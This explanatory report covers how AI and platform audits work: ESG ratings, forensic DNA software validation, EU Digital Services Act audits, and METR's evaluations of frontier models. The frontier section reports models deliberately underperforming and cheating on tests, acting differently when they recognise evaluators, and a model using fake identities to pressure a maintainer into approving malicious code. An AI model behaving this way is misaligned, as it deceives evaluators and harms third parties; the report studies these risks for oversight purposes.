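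Research on ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues, gives some idea of what a proper study might find. Investors use these ratings much as customers might use AI audits, and rating agencies disagree widely. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean the scores always moved together. Credit ratings from the largest agencies correlate at more than 0.9.

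Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories, such as water use and labour practices, and estimated how each agency combined them. From this, they attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weights. The agencies disagreed mostly because they scored the same subject with different indicators. For labour practices, one might count lawsuits by workers and another might measure staff turnover.

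They also found a "rater effect", in which a company that did well with an agency in one category tended to do well with that agency in others. An agency's general impression of a company may influence its judgment of the details. An AI auditor impressed by a client's engineers could likewise judge the client's bias tests too favourably, and being paid by the client adds to the pressure to do so.

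The percentages probably won't carry over exactly to AI audits. ESG agencies rate companies largely from outside, and they give scores, so they have no pass mark to disagree about. An AI auditor's verdict may depend heavily on a threshold, as with the tools near 0.8. But the finding suggests that a common list of topics may not make AI audits comparable. The New York audits already share a list of groups and a formula, and much of the variation between them comes from the data and how auditors apply the formula.

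### When auditors agree on a weak standard

A written standard can lead auditors to agree without making their audits good. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard for probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA that may come from several people. The software estimates how much more likely the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if they didn't. The result depends partly on the analyst's choices, such as how many contributors to assume.

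Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory must test it in a validation study, which Jin and colleagues treat as a kind of audit. One purpose is to establish the range of samples on which the software performs acceptably, and US courts have excluded results from samples outside that range. In 2020, a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published the standard for these studies, ASB 018, under rules that require openness and consensus. AI auditors do not yet have a standard developed through that sort of process.

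Jin and colleagues checked five public validation reports against the standard's formal requirements and found that all five could count as compliant. But when they compared the reports with the standard's aims, they found gaps at every stage of the audit, from its scope to the final report. Testing was meant to cover the wider system, including the people who use the software, but the laboratories mainly measured the software's performance. Failures found in testing were also meant to lead to limits on use, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They also left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims.

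The wording of the standard makes this possible. Under some requirements, laboratories need only "address" or "consider" a matter, and important terms are undefined. A laboratory might "consider" samples with five contributors by writing a paragraph about how rarely it sees them. Five reports are a small sample, and a laboratory may have done more than it wrote down. The researchers also had to interpret the standard's goals themselves. But a few examples are enough for their argument, because it concerns what the standard allows.

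Two reviewers who checked these five reports against ASB 018 could agree that all of them complied. Kappa wouldn't reveal the problem, because if both reviewers pass everything, chance agreement is 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A judge could easily find compliance reassuring, and in *United States v. Anderson* a federal court counted compliance with standards, including the board's, in favour of admitting the software's results. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what and how much testing is required at minimum. A laboratory might then have to test the software on mixtures from four people before using it on such mixtures in casework, and a reviewer could see from the report whether it had.

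## Audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to be audited every year and to publish the reports, which are among the few detailed public records of AI audits. For each obligation in the law, the reports give the auditor's criteria, tests and conclusion. They show how several audit firms apply the same law to similar companies before anyone has settled what its hardest parts require.

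### What the auditors have to judge

Auditors can easily check some obligations, such as the requirement that a platform give public authorities a single point of contact. Articles 34 and 35 are much harder to audit. Article 34 requires a platform to identify and assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and public health. The platform must also consider how its recommender system, the algorithm that chooses what each user sees, affects those risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it identifies.

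The European Commission, which enforces these rules, set out how to audit compliance with them in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. Auditors must analyse whether the platform assessed its risks diligently and whether its measures to reduce them work. They must reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance.

Suppose a video platform changes its algorithm to favour videos that people watch to the end, and teenagers start to see more videos about extreme dieting. The auditor has to decide whether the company should have foreseen this, how many such videos are too many, and whether a warning screen is an adequate response. Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation sets a numerical threshold for these decisions.

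CCIA Europe (2023), a trade group for technology companies, suggested limiting the first audits to yes-or-no obligations until regulators and courts had clarified the others. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm, asked for limited assurance in the first year so that platforms and auditors would have time to agree on how to interpret the criteria. The Commission instead required reasonable assurance, which is a higher level, from the start.

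### The first cycle

The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms. Albert reviewed all 19 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures and documents when assessing systemic risk. They looked at whether the platform had a formal process for assessing risks, had matched each risk with a measure to address it, and had its paperwork in order. Most then gave a conclusion of "positive" or "positive with comments", which includes recommendations for improvement.

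The recommendations were also procedural. A platform must assess risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None said that a particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required deciding what counts as critical.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only firm to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but didn't produce it. FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and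 FTI expected X to consider whether leaving them up also created risks.

FTI may have been a stricter auditor, or X may have been a less compliant platform. With one auditor and one client, the reports can't show which. However, several of FTI's findings were about missing analysis or documents, and another auditor could have checked for the same gaps on any platform.

### Who decides what the law means

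In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel searched most of the first reports for each auditor's interpretation of the law and found very little. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of each obligation into the space for audit criteria and added Facebook's own definitions of terms where it had them. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

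Some of Facebook's definitions are generous. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold began at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block on the user's content in the country concerned. EY did not question that definition in its report.

The delegated regulation is partly responsible, because it requires auditors to base their criteria on information that includes the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this can only mean using compatible measurements, since the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's interpretation of it. Auditors who interpreted the law themselves would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but Holznagel considers this an advantage while the law's meaning is unsettled.

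Publishing the platform's definitions has some value. Before the audit, outsiders didn't know that Facebook's threshold was seven, and now a regulator can challenge it.

### Declining to conclude during an investigation

In the first audit cycle, auditors issued disclaimers of opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's.

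The firms were following guidance from their industry coalition, the European Contact Group, whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. According to Albert, the group advised auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission was already investigating. Its stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects the group also wanted to protect auditors, who could face legal or professional trouble if they passed a platform shortly before the Commission fined it.

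Holznagel considers the practice unlawful. Article 37 of the DSA, which requires the audits, says nothing that would let an auditor skip an obligation because of an investigation. Holznagel looks for other justifications and rejects each:

- Confidential information is a reason to remove passages from the published report, but the auditor can still do the work.
- An auditor might be unable to conclude if the platform refused to cooperate, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully and imposed no limits.
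- Companies have only a weak right not to incriminate themselves, and the auditors didn't rely on it.

However, the delegated regulation arguably obliges auditors to test more when a platform is under investigation. It requires tests when auditors have reasonable doubts about compliance, and outside information such as a regulator's report can raise those doubts. Holznagel would count the opening of an investigation as such information.

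The auditors can partly defend themselves by pointing out that both the DSA and the delegated regulation require an explanation when an auditor can't reach an opinion, so the law allows for this to happen sometimes. The dispute is therefore about whether an investigation makes it impossible to gather enough evidence. It is hard to argue that it does when the platform has handed over everything the auditor requested.

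### X changes its auditor

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X cited the Commission's open investigation, the uncertain meaning of the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the second audit cycle.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten obligations that the Commission was investigating, including the main ones on systemic risk. BDO said it could not identify all the risks or design suitable tests because it hadn't obtained enough documentation of the reasons for the Commission's proceedings or the benchmarks behind them. FTI had reached negative conclusions on some of the same obligations a year earlier, when the investigation was already open.

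X reported that no event during the ten-month audit period had triggered another 14 obligations, including the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. BDO assessed only the design of X's processes for these obligations, not how they worked in practice.

Albert sees the switch as a sign that platforms may be able to replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one, though the motive is an inference. The DSA doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and other EU rules make companies change auditors periodically to protect independence. But of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. X could also expect a member of the European Contact Group to follow the group's guidance. Whatever X intended, the negative conclusions about X on systemic risk disappeared without any auditor finding that it had fixed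 the problems.

### Why nearly every platform gets a negative overall opinion

Auditors give a conclusion on each obligation and then an overall opinion. BDO's report sets out the rule for combining them:

- The overall opinion is positive if every conclusion is positive.
- It is positive with comments if at least one conclusion has comments and none is negative.
- It is negative if even one conclusion is negative.

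A platform can therefore meet 74 of 75 obligations and still get a negative overall opinion. If each of the 75 obligations had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, about 99% of platforms would have at least one. The chance for each obligation would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the platforms to avoid a negative overall opinion. Real failures cluster on particular platforms, so the true figures are less extreme. But the overall opinion is still almost useless for comparing platforms, because a company that sends some notifications late gets the same opinion as one that has ignored its risks to children.

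The rule doesn't cover cases where an auditor reaches no conclusion on some obligations, and auditors have handled these differently. BDO gave X no negative conclusions but called its overall opinion "'Negative' (Qualified)" because of ten obligations under investigation. It wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments. BDO explained that it lacked the evidence to form a conclusion on those ten, which in a financial audit would lead to a disclaimer or a qualified opinion. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same difficulty in the second cycle and gave no overall opinion. A reader who saw only the overall results would think that X had done worse than Facebook, but the results differed because the auditors labelled the same lack of a conclusion differently.

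### What improved in the second cycle

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 reports published in late 2025 with those from the year before. KPMG audited TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon in the first cycle and sells advice on DSA compliance. Its counts come from public reports, so others can check them.

KPMG describes a steady improvement. Positive conclusions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. But the share of overall opinions that were negative barely changed, from 84% in the first cycle to 83% in the second.

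The percentages for single obligations add up to 100 without disclaimers, the cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, so disclaimers can make the results look better. For example, a platform might receive 80 positive conclusions, 10 positive with comments and 10 negative. If the Commission then investigates the ten failures and the auditor stops giving conclusions on them, 89% of the remaining 90 conclusions are positive and none is negative, although the platform has changed nothing. X's change of auditor also made the results look better. The second cycle included four platforms that hadn't been in the first. KPMG doesn't estimate how much of the improvement these changes explain.

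KPMG's figures for individual obligations do include the missing conclusions, and they are more informative:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences those risks, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Take measures against the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
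| Tell people promptly what became of the content they reported, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were about eight times as likely to fail a platform for how it notified people as for its assessment of systemic risks. The more likely explanation is that an auditor can check the date on a message, but needs a view of what a good risk assessment contains before failing one. Platforms may instead be better at analysing systemic risks, such as threats to elections, than at sending messages on time. The obligation to keep the documents behind the risk assessment is also easy to check, and auditors reached a positive conclusion on it in 87% of cases.

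KPMG found that platforms' frameworks for assessing risk had matured. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, an analysis by two civil society groups, compared the platforms' first and second risk reports and found no meaningful change in how they describe and address threats to elections and public debate. Both findings can be right, because a company can formalise and better document its process while its reports say much the same about elections.

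Such comparisons are sensitive to the counting method. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first cycle and a higher share of them than any other platform in the second. But its second report gave conclusions for whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each one to every obligation within the article, so a single failure could count several times.

### Samples of 25

Auditors test how a platform handles notices or complaints by examining a sample of cases. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared what the first audit reports disclosed about sampling, and found that EY disclosed the most. EY examined 25 cases if there were more than 250, and otherwise examined 10% of them, with a minimum of five. When a sample of 25 contained an exception, EY tested at least 15 more cases.

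By the formula for clean samples given earlier for chatbots, 25 cases without a failure support an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate. One failure in 40 cases supports almost the same bound. EY's report on Snapchat used an error margin of 5%, but a process that fails 5% of the time would still produce 25 clean cases about 28% of the time. An auditor would need 59 clean cases to support a bound of 5% at the usual confidence level.

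A small sample may be enough to check an automatic confirmation message, as with the encryption checks described earlier. It is weaker evidence about decisions on whether a post is illegal, because those decisions depend on the language, the context and the person or model that decides. The EU has 24 official languages, so a random sample of 25 decisions might contain none in Estonian or Maltese. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend sampling separately within groups such as languages or types of content, and having at least two people classify each item to measure how often they agree.

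KPMG and Deloitte disclosed less than EY about how they sampled. KPMG said it sampled at random and took larger samples where the risk was higher. Deloitte used both statistical samples and its own judgment, and referred to mathematical models without naming them. Of the three, only EY gave enough detail for the calculation above, but Sekwenz and colleagues note that EY didn't explain which attributes it had checked in each sample or which risks they related to.

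### How auditors tested the algorithms

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four first-cycle reports on three obligations that depend on algorithms. The auditors had measured different things:

| Obligation | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Couldn't establish that the settings had worked throughout the period |
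| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users had stated | Left TikTok's methods of determining age unexamined because of an investigation |
| Don't target advertising by sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers couldn't select such data | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data | Tested that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

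EY used different tests for YouTube and for Meta's platforms, so tests vary within an audit firm as well as between firms. A platform could pass one test and fail another. For example, a settings page can be easy to find but have no effect on what the user sees. Likewise, blocking the word "diabetes" doesn't stop an advertiser from reaching people with diabetes through their interest in glucose monitors.

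Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY gave YouTube positive ones on claims for which it published no figures. If that pattern is general, an auditor that is frank about its methods makes its client look worse. Four reports are too few to show that it is general. The researchers saw only the public versions, so EY may have had figures it didn't publish.

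Holznagel found a more basic limit in the same reports. EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in theirs. EY did inspect documentation and code, for example to confirm that the main factors in YouTube's recommendations matched the published description. But an algorithm can match its description and still promote harmful videos. The DSA also requires platforms to offer recommendations that don't use profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't keep this setting after users chose it, and EY's reports did not mention the problem.

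According to KPMG, auditors gave between 13% and 25% of platforms negative conclusions on the obligations specific to recommender systems in the first audit cycle, and gave none in the second. Many platforms still gave too little detail about how their systems weigh different factors.

Solarova and colleagues propose testing the algorithms from outside with simulated users. To check the rule on advertising to minors, an auditor could create accounts for simulated teenagers aged 14 to 17 and adults aged 18 to 25 with the same interests, and have them watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor would then compare how many advertisements matched each user's interests. Unlike most of the tests in the table, which check what the platform has put in place, this one measures what the platform does.

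Their suggested decision rule, however, is to conclude that the platform profiles minors if minors don't see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults. A small test often fails to detect a real difference, so an auditor with only a few accounts would tend to find compliant platforms at fault. The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses, including that simulated users don't behave like real ones and that such studies have been hard to replicate.

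### Whether the auditors' caution is justified

The auditors can make a reasonable case for disclaiming a conclusion. Professional rules forbid them to reach one without enough evidence, and nobody has settled what a diligent assessment of systemic risk looks like. An auditor that guesses may mislead readers, and the Commission may contradict it within months. With a disclaimer, readers at least know that they have no assurance.

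The argument about hidden evidence is the weaker part of this case. The Commission gathers much of its evidence by asking platforms for information. KPMG counted 58 such requests, 15 of which had led to investigations. Systemic risk was the most common subject. The DSA gives auditors access to all relevant data, so an auditor can ask the platform for its replies. The Commission may also have complaints or research that the auditor can't see, but it could have these for any obligation, including ones it hasn't yet decided to investigate.

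Uncertainty about the law is a better reason for caution, but the firms haven't applied it consistently. EY reached conclusions on YouTube's risk assessment but declined to do so on Facebook's, although Article 34 was equally vague for both. This suggests that EY declined because of the investigation, not because it lacked benchmarks. Waiting for the Commission can also take a long time. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, and two years later it had fined X €120 million over transparency but had not decided the systemic risk part.

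An auditor that can't reach a verdict can still run tests and publish the results. For example, it could report that a platform had no written assessment of how its recommender system affects elections, without saying whether this breaches Article 34. BDO wrote that it was unable "to test and opine" on the ten obligations, so its report gave readers neither test results nor a verdict on them. FTI's report gave both, and its findings about missing documents will still hold even if the Commission eventually rejects its legal conclusions.

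The criticism that auditors' caution leaves the audits with little substance is fair for obligations under investigation, which mostly concern the largest social networks, but overstated for the audits as a whole. Auditors failed 43% of platforms on notifications, and platforms have had to publish definitions they previously kept private. On systemic risk, auditors do reach conclusions about platforms that aren't under investigation, but a positive conclusion is mainly evidence that the company followed a process.

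The Commission could resolve much of this by saying whether it accepts the disclaimers. It had not formally addressed them when Albert wrote in December 2025, and it appears to have made no public statement since. Holznagel suggests that the Commission could also treat an inadequate audit as a platform's breach of the DSA, question an auditor's qualifications or revise the delegated regulation.

### The third cycle

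Reports from the third cycle began to appear in late November 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed those available on 1 December, when some were still missing. The main change is that most companies now compare their practices with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which say, for example, that platforms with high-risk content should verify users' ages rather than rely on the ages users give.

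Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI had been willing to fail X without such guidelines, so the guidelines may not have decided Pornhub's rating. But they give more cautious auditors something to cite when a platform falls short. The third audit cycle also adds a code of conduct on disinformation to what auditors review, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

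The platforms now discuss generative AI throughout their risk assessments. Google added the risks that people will use AI when thinking about suicide and that they will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X, which the Commission is investigating over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, discussed such images mainly as something people make elsewhere.

Auditors will soon have to judge a chatbot as a service in its own right. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra obligations (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*), and the first yearly audit should follow in 2027. Under the Commission's guidelines on minors, platforms shouldn't switch on AI chatbots automatically, but this is of little use to an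 auditor when the whole service is a chatbot.

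## How evaluators judge frontier AI models and their developers

DSA auditors can at least start from a statute, but evaluators of frontier AI models have no accepted standard that sets limits for the dangers they judge, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The worst of these harms have few or no precedents, so evaluators can't learn from past cases as accountants learn from past frauds. Their tests also quickly become saturated, meaning that models solve almost every task and the test can no longer show how far the models' abilities extend. The developer owns most of the evidence and decides who may see it.

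Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that people should talk about "verifying" and "auditing" yet. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks meant to detect this. Cotra works at METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but wrote in a personal capacity.

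Evaluators have no pass mark for frontier AI models, so they compare the models with skilled people, try to show that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause a disaster, or examine the developer's argument that the risk is low.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and models are usually several times faster.

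METR calculates it in three steps:

1. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. It gives an AI agent six attempts at each task. Reviewers check for cheating and for runs that ended because the agent's computing budget was too small.
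3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table uses invented values of 8 hours for h and 1 for k.

| Length of task for a human expert | Model's chance of success |
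|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |
| 152 hours | 5% |

The top of the table is most relevant to a business that wants dependable help, while the bottom is more relevant to an evaluator worried about misuse, because a criminal with time to spare may need only one success. If attempts at the 152-hour task were independent, 20 of them would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks and failed every time on another third.

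The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

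To judge whether a model with a 27-hour horizon is safe, an evaluator also has to decide which dangerous projects resemble METR's tasks and how long an expert would need for them. If an expert would need 200 hours for one such project, the evaluator might find a 27-hour horizon reassuring, but a colleague who thought the project could be split into ten shorter tasks would disagree.

### How accurate the time horizon is

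A test can't show which of two models is more capable if both solve all of it, and METR has had a similar problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, discussed METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved so much of the test that the few remaining tasks had a large effect on the result. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too low. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

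Longer tasks help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it released the earlier version of its test suite in January, and had estimated the rest. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. At the current rate of progress, tasks four times as long would keep up with the models for about seven more months. In a year the horizon would be about 270 hours, and one person would need nearly seven working weeks to attempt a single task of that length.

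The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

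Time horizons also measure difficulty unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times are new to the project, so they are slower than someone who already knows it. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long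 as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because other people made these extrapolations, the comparison is better evidence against their forecasts than against METR's measurements. Still, an evaluator who used the chart to decide whether a model could do a developer's research would probably overestimate the model's ability.

### Showing that a model can't do the harm

The simplest argument for safety is that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. An evaluator describes a way the model could cause a catastrophe, lists the abilities the model would need and tests for them. If the model clearly lacks one essential ability, the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the model's safeguards work or whether it would try to cause harm.

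As with the 300 clean tests of the tutoring chatbot, how much evaluators can learn from a model's failure depends on how hard they tried to make it succeed. The model might also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR checked for this in GPT-5 by using AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR decide that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it revealed many cases of cheating. METR's conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's word, because the company's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

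Reading a model's reasoning may now be less useful to evaluators. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt describes research by Transluce, the independent laboratory he leads, on how models' behaviour changes with who they believe they are talking to. Their behaviour differed little on average, but they gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI laboratories. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, which makes it harder for evaluators to tell whether a model is behaving differently for the test.

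The argument that a model is unable to cause harm also stops working as models improve. An evaluator can't say that a model programs too poorly to be dangerous once it programs as well as experts do. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model wouldn't attempt it.

### Reviewing the developer's argument

Some developers now write these arguments down in risk reports, and outside evaluators review them. An early example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examines Anthropic's argument that there was a very low but not negligible risk of two Claude models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions.

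A reviewer can accept a risk report's conclusion without accepting its reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

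METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A simple pass or fail would have hidden that METR's agreement depended on this later evidence. The evidence existed only because people had been using the model for months, so a reviewer couldn't count on having anything similar before a release.

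### A review of a threshold that may have been crossed

METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

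METR had unusually good access because it did the review as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

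METR compared Anthropic's recent rate of improvement with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The answer depended on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
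| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. The estimates concern well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely progress on them matches real-world progress.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

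More data might narrow these ranges, but someone would still have to decide what to do when a range includes the limit. A developer could treat a threshold as crossed only when the evidence shows it has been, or assume it has been crossed until the evidence shows otherwise. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a limit of 2, the first rule lets the developer continue, and the second triggers the precautions it has promised. The second rule seems better suited to an early warning, since a late warning is of little use.

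### What evaluators may see and publish

Readers can't check for themselves the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

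Anthropic also limited what METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

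The terms of a review can vary greatly, even between reviews of the same report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed the wording slightly but did not change any conclusions. Without METR's note on the terms, a reader could easily assume that this review and the eleven-week study used the same evidence.

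Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), that it has started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR will publish its results. Krywko reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the company could redact information for security, legal privilege or commercial secrecy, but not because a finding was unfavourable.

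Critics in Krywko's article doubt this is enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a right to redact defeats the purpose. He also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none. But auditors who share an office with employees may befriend them and find them harder to criticise. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

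The November study partly supports the critics, because the redactions did remove the most useful evidence. But METR published its view that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold, which is hard to reconcile with complete capture. To reduce the problem of redactions, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Outsiders would then not have to rely on the evaluator alone, though they would still have to trust someone who had seen the full report.

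### A test by a government institute

Government institutes usually test models directly instead of reviewing a company's argument. Bot Mutiny summarises a case from the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the model used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

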